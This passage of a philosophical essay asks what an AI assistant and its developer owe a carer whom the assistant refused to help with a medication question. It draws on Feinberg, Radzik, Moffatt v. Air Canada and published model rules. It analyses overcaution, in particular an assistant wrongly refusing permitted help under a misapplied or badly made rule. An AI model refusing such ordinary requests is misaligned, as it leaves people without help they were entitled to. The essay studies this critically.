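"I had to" can also mean either that refusing was right or that the speaker had no choice. A pharmacist would probably mean the first, but for an assistant the second is close to literally true. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users can't switch off the hard rules, and that OpenAI wants models to follow its order of authority "even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case." If the assistant had no choice, the people at the developer who did have one must justify the refusal.

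Some readers will still feel that the carer deserves more than sympathy and a good reason, because the carer and the parent had a terrible night so that other people would be safer. Those readers are right, but their point is a better argument for making amends than for apologizing.

### The cabin

Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, imagines a hiker caught in a sudden, life-threatening blizzard in the mountains. The hiker finds a locked, empty cabin, smashes a window and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks the hiker is plainly justified. He also thinks it would be fitting for the hiker to express regret for the damage, and that the hiker owes the owner for the window, food and furniture.

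He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Judith Thomson. To infringe a right is to act against it, and to violate it is to do so wrongly. The hiker infringed the owner's right without violating it.

Other philosophers would deny that the hiker infringed any right. They might say that the owner had only a presumptive right, which gave way to the hiker's need, or that a full statement of the right would include an exception for blizzards. Feinberg answers that the hiker would then owe the owner no compensation. The hiker might feel sympathy for the owner or make a charitable gift, but that isn't the same as compensating the owner.

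His answer isn't conclusive, because it may be fair to pay for three days of food and warmth whether or not anyone had a right not to be made to supply them. On either explanation, though, the hiker owes amends despite having done nothing wrong.

An AI agent can easily end up in the hiker's position. Suppose the agent that arranges the nurses' visits also pays the bills. It receives an invoice that shows every sign of fraud and holds the payment. The invoice turns out to be real, and the nursing agency charges the family a late fee. The agent was right to hold the payment, but the company that runs it should pay the fee, not the family.

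Feinberg's argument fits the refused carer less well, because the carer didn't own the answer as the cabin's owner owned the cabin, and declining to help someone is not usually taking something from them. The argument applies only if the carer had some claim to an answer. A company can create such a claim by selling the assistant to families as a help with home nursing, or by making a public commitment. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, committed the company to giving users of products such as ChatGPT "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information".

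The two cases also differ in who benefits. The hiker broke in to survive, whereas the assistant refused in order to protect patients and strangers whom a wrong answer might have harmed. Those people will never know about the refusal and can't be expected to pay for it. The developer chose the rule and makes money from the product, so it is the fairest candidate to pay.

Paying every refused user would be unworkable, because people who had meant to misuse the drug would claim too. Feinberg thinks we owe nothing to the heirs of an attacker we kill in self-defence. But if the attacker has tied a child to the front of his tank, and we can survive only by blowing up the tank, Feinberg thinks we have a strong obligation to set things straight somehow with the child's parents. The assistant's rule likewise affects both would-be poisoners and carers, and the developer can't tell them apart any better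 than the assistant could. The developer could instead pay for something only the carers would want, such as more nurses on the night line.

### A good rule, misapplied

If the assistant refused to explain a label that its rule allowed it to explain, it made a mistake. A pharmacist who made the same mistake would clearly owe the carer an apology. If the assistant can't be responsible for its mistakes, what is owed depends on whether the developer was careless.

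Developers know that their models will misapply some rules, so they can't be surprised when a model wrongly refuses someone. When OpenAI tested its models on scenarios based on the Model Spec, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These models are no longer the newest, and the tests cover every kind of behaviour with a few examples of each, so the figures don't measure how often models wrongly refuse users.

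It isn't wrong to sell a product just because it will sometimes fail. A hospital knows that its nurses will occasionally misread a chart. It doesn't wrong its patients by employing them, but it is expected to pay when a misreading hurts somebody. The developer should likewise correct the mistake and compensate the carer, even if it took reasonable care. If it didn't take reasonable care, for instance because it tested the model thoroughly for dangerous answers but never for needless refusals, it also owes an apology.

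The assistant can make one useful kind of amends itself, by explaining the label now. The carer has another night ahead.

Published rules help here because they let people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature", as OpenAI puts it. But when training has taught a model to depart from the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and fixes it by changing either the model's behaviour or the Spec. A developer could therefore rewrite a rule that its model misapplied so that the model's behaviour complies with it. OpenAI publishes dated versions of the Spec, which makes this easier to catch. If refusing the carer was wrong at the time, changing the rule later doesn't make it right.

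### A bad rule

If the rule was bad, the developer can't call the refusal an error, because the assistant worked as intended. The developer wronged the carer by imposing a rule without considering who would suffer from it. It owes the carer an apology and probably compensation, and it owes everyone a better rule.

The new rule will mostly help other people. If the parent dies that week, the rule comes too late to help the carer practically. It could still matter in the way Hieronymi describes, by marking the refusal as unacceptable, but only if somebody tells the carer.

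One might also blame the assistant for obeying, since a pharmacist who followed a cruel rule would still be to blame. Developers generally don't want their models to make such judgments freely. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for many people. That policy is reasonable, but a developer that asks its models to obey takes on responsibility for the orders it gives them.

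A developer might plausibly write a rule to protect itself. One of OpenAI's stated goals for the Spec is to maintain its "license to operate" by protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. There is nothing wrong with that in itself, since a bankrupt developer can't help carers. But if a rule serves no other purpose, it protects the company by leaving users worse off.

People outside the company are more likely to notice such rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 1,000 people about how the company's models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed some of the parts they disagreed with.

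### Which parts of making amends need a person

The philosopher Linda Radzik thinks a wrongdoer mainly has to repair a relationship. According to Calhoun's review of Radzik's 2009 book (both titled *Making Amends*), Radzik holds that wrongdoers in effect tell their victims that they are worth less. To make amends, the wrongdoer has to become trustworthy, withdraw the insult and repair the harm. If this succeeds, the victim has reason to stop treating the person as a wrongdoer.

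Repairing the harm is the part of amends that depends least on who does it. But Radzik argues that repair can't be all there is to amends, or a payment from a third party would do as well as one from the wrongdoer. She adds that nobody can simply give back trust, health or a sense of security.

Becoming trustworthy is partly an engineering problem. If the assistant misread its rule, engineers can retrain it until it explains labels reliably. But for Radzik, a trustworthy person also regards others as equally valuable, and it is doubtful whether current models regard anyone in any way. If the rule itself was bad, the developer has to become trustworthy, and retraining the assistant does not achieve that.

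Only the person or organization that gave an insult can withdraw it. If the assistant misapplied a sensible rule, there may have been no insult, since nobody had decided that the carer's night didn't matter. The bad rule was insulting because the developer had thought about its own risk and forgotten people like the carer. The assistant can't withdraw that insult on its own authority, any more than a receptionist could withdraw an employer's.

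Radzik holds that guilt and remorse matter because of the beliefs and attitudes that come with them, not because they hurt. This makes it easier for companies and machines to qualify as making amends than it is on Shoemaker's view, though a machine would still need those attitudes.

Radzik's most controversial claim is that victims usually have a duty to reconcile with someone who has fully made amends. One of her reasons is that a victim who refuses treats the wrongdoer as incapable of change. Calhoun thinks this duty is too demanding, because a victim may reasonably trust the wrongdoer less than before. She suggests that wrongdoers sometimes prove themselves by asking for less trust, as when someone who has betrayed a confidence stops asking to hear secrets. An assistant could do something similar by telling the carer to check its reading of the label with the pharmacist.

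The carer has no duty to reconcile with a product. Refusing to hear out a repentant friend may be disrespectful, but deleting the app disrespects no one unless the assistant is a moral agent.

### Who can pay

An AI system usually owns nothing, so it can't bear the cost of a repair. The company pays when its chatbot grants a refund, and a customer billed by usage may even pay for an agent to redo its own bad work.

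OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec includes an example of a customer service assistant for an invented company, Acme Corp. The company tells the assistant that it can't give refunds, because shop staff have to approve them. If customers complain and ask for one, the assistant is told to use "empathetic language" when explaining that it can't comply, but not to reveal that instruction. In the reply OpenAI recommends, the assistant tells a customer who asks for a refund that it isn't authorized to give one. This is honest about refunds, but the company ordered the sympathy in advance, and the assistant can't offer customers anything else.

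*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) gives the reasons for a well-known decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The case concerned wrong information rather than a refusal. The customer received amends, but the machine took no part in making them.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about its reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. This was wrong. The reply linked to a page on which Air Canada ruled out applications after travel, but Moffatt relied on the chatbot, booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied on November 17.

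Air Canada did not pay. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline also offered a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, but Moffatt didn't accept it.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers understood the airline to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission." The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. It found that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another, and that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to ensure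 its chatbot was accurate.

Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. (The damages seem to be $10 short, because Rivers used a total of $1,630.36 for two tickets that cost $794.98 and $845.38, or $1,640.36 together.) As Business Law Today points out, the tribunal is not a court, but its decision is a useful reminder that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do.

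If Air Canada's argument had succeeded, responsibility would have passed to the chatbot, which had no money. Moffatt had asked for money, and the award repaired the harm. The employee's email, which contained an admission and a planned correction, had met a small part of Radzik's other requirements. Rivers ordered neither an apology nor a change to the chatbot. Because a tribunal had to order the payment, it is little evidence of whether the airline had become more trustworthy.

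The carer would have a harder time than Moffatt claiming compensation. Moffatt's loss was the difference between two fares, and a night of pain can't be priced that way. Moffatt had also relied on a false statement, whereas a refusal may contain none. The misapplied rule is the closest parallel to Moffatt's case, because the assistant told the carer that it couldn't help when it could, and the carer believed it.

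### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's current rules date from October 29, 2026, when the company reorganized its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty covers what the model does as well as what it knows, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet the new standard, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

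In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version of the spec with an older one and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The examples in the 2025 version are therefore probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants, though OpenAI has since changed some defaults and dropped much of its detailed style advice.

In that version, OpenAI told its models not to shame people when refusing their requests, and not to mislead users by following a higher-priority instruction without saying so. For example, if a business had told the assistant to use only metric units and a user asked for a distance in miles, the assistant should say that it couldn't answer in miles and give the distance in kilometres. OpenAI counted "Sorry, I can't help with that" as a violation in this case because it was unhelpful.

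The assistant was supposed to give medical information but leave definitive advice to professionals. If a user felt dizzy on standing up, it should explain the usual cause and say when to see a doctor, without giving a diagnosis. By this standard, "I can't advise on doses" was a poor reply even if the assistant was right not to name an interval, because it could have explained why the spacing between doses matters and whom to call. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company had moved in this direction in September 2025 by adopting a refusal style called "safe completion", which it expected to make replies near a safety boundary more helpful and transparent.

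Two other changes in those notes are relevant to mistakes. Since September 2025, OpenAI has asked agents to disclose any irreversible side effects of their actions. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which bears on promises such as "I will do better". Both changes concern accuracy more than contrition, so a model could satisfy them by reporting that it had deleted a file and couldn't restore it, without apologizing.

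In the January 2026 version of its constitution, the rules for its Claude models, Anthropic asked Claude to say when it is declining a request, though not always why, and not to pass off deliberately weakened work as its full effort. Businesses that use Claude can restrict what it does, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. Anthropic also wanted Claude to take ownership of its mistakes, care about their consequences and try to learn from them, without excessive self-reproach.

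Taking ownership is close to accepting responsibility, so Claude's admissions could come to sound like full apologies. A full apology is appropriate when Claude has misapplied a rule, but it would be misleading if Anthropic had written a bad rule, because Claude would then be taking ownership of the company's decision.

### What each could honestly say

To be honest with the user, the assistant should not express remorse it may not have or make promises it can't keep. The developer should say which of the three things happened.

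| | The assistant | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound rule, correctly applied | "I didn't tell you how far apart to give the doses, and I would refuse again tonight. I can't see the prescription, and a wrong answer could stop your parent's breathing. You both had a terrible night as a result. The doctor can tell you the interval now, and I can help you write down what to ask." | "We made the rule that stopped the assistant from answering you. We think it is right, and we are keeping it. But you and your parent paid for it, and the number we gave you was no use at that hour. We are paying for more nurses on the line." |
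| Sound rule, misapplied | "You sent me the label and asked what it meant. I'm allowed to explain labels, so I was wrong to refuse. Here is what it means, but please check it with the pharmacist. I can't promise that this won't happen in another conversation." | "Our assistant should have answered you. We had tested it for dangerous answers but not for refusals like this one, and we should have. We are sorry. We have added questions like yours to our tests, and we would like to compensate you." |
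| Bad rule | "I refused because I'm not allowed to discuss doses with anyone. I didn't make that rule and I can't change it. This is how to reach the people who can." | "We told the assistant never to discuss doses because we were afraid of a lawsuit. We didn't think about people caring for the dying. That was wrong, and it was our decision, not the assistant's mistake. We are sorry. We changed the rule today, and we would like to compensate you." |

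Neither the assistant nor the developer apologizes for a justified refusal. If the assistant misapplies a rule, it admits the mistake in words that are true whether or not it can feel remorse.

The developer's apology for the bad rule is the hardest to get. The company's lawyers would probably cross out the admission that it made the rule because it was afraid of a lawsuit. The carer would then have an apology for a bad night, but not for the decision that caused it.
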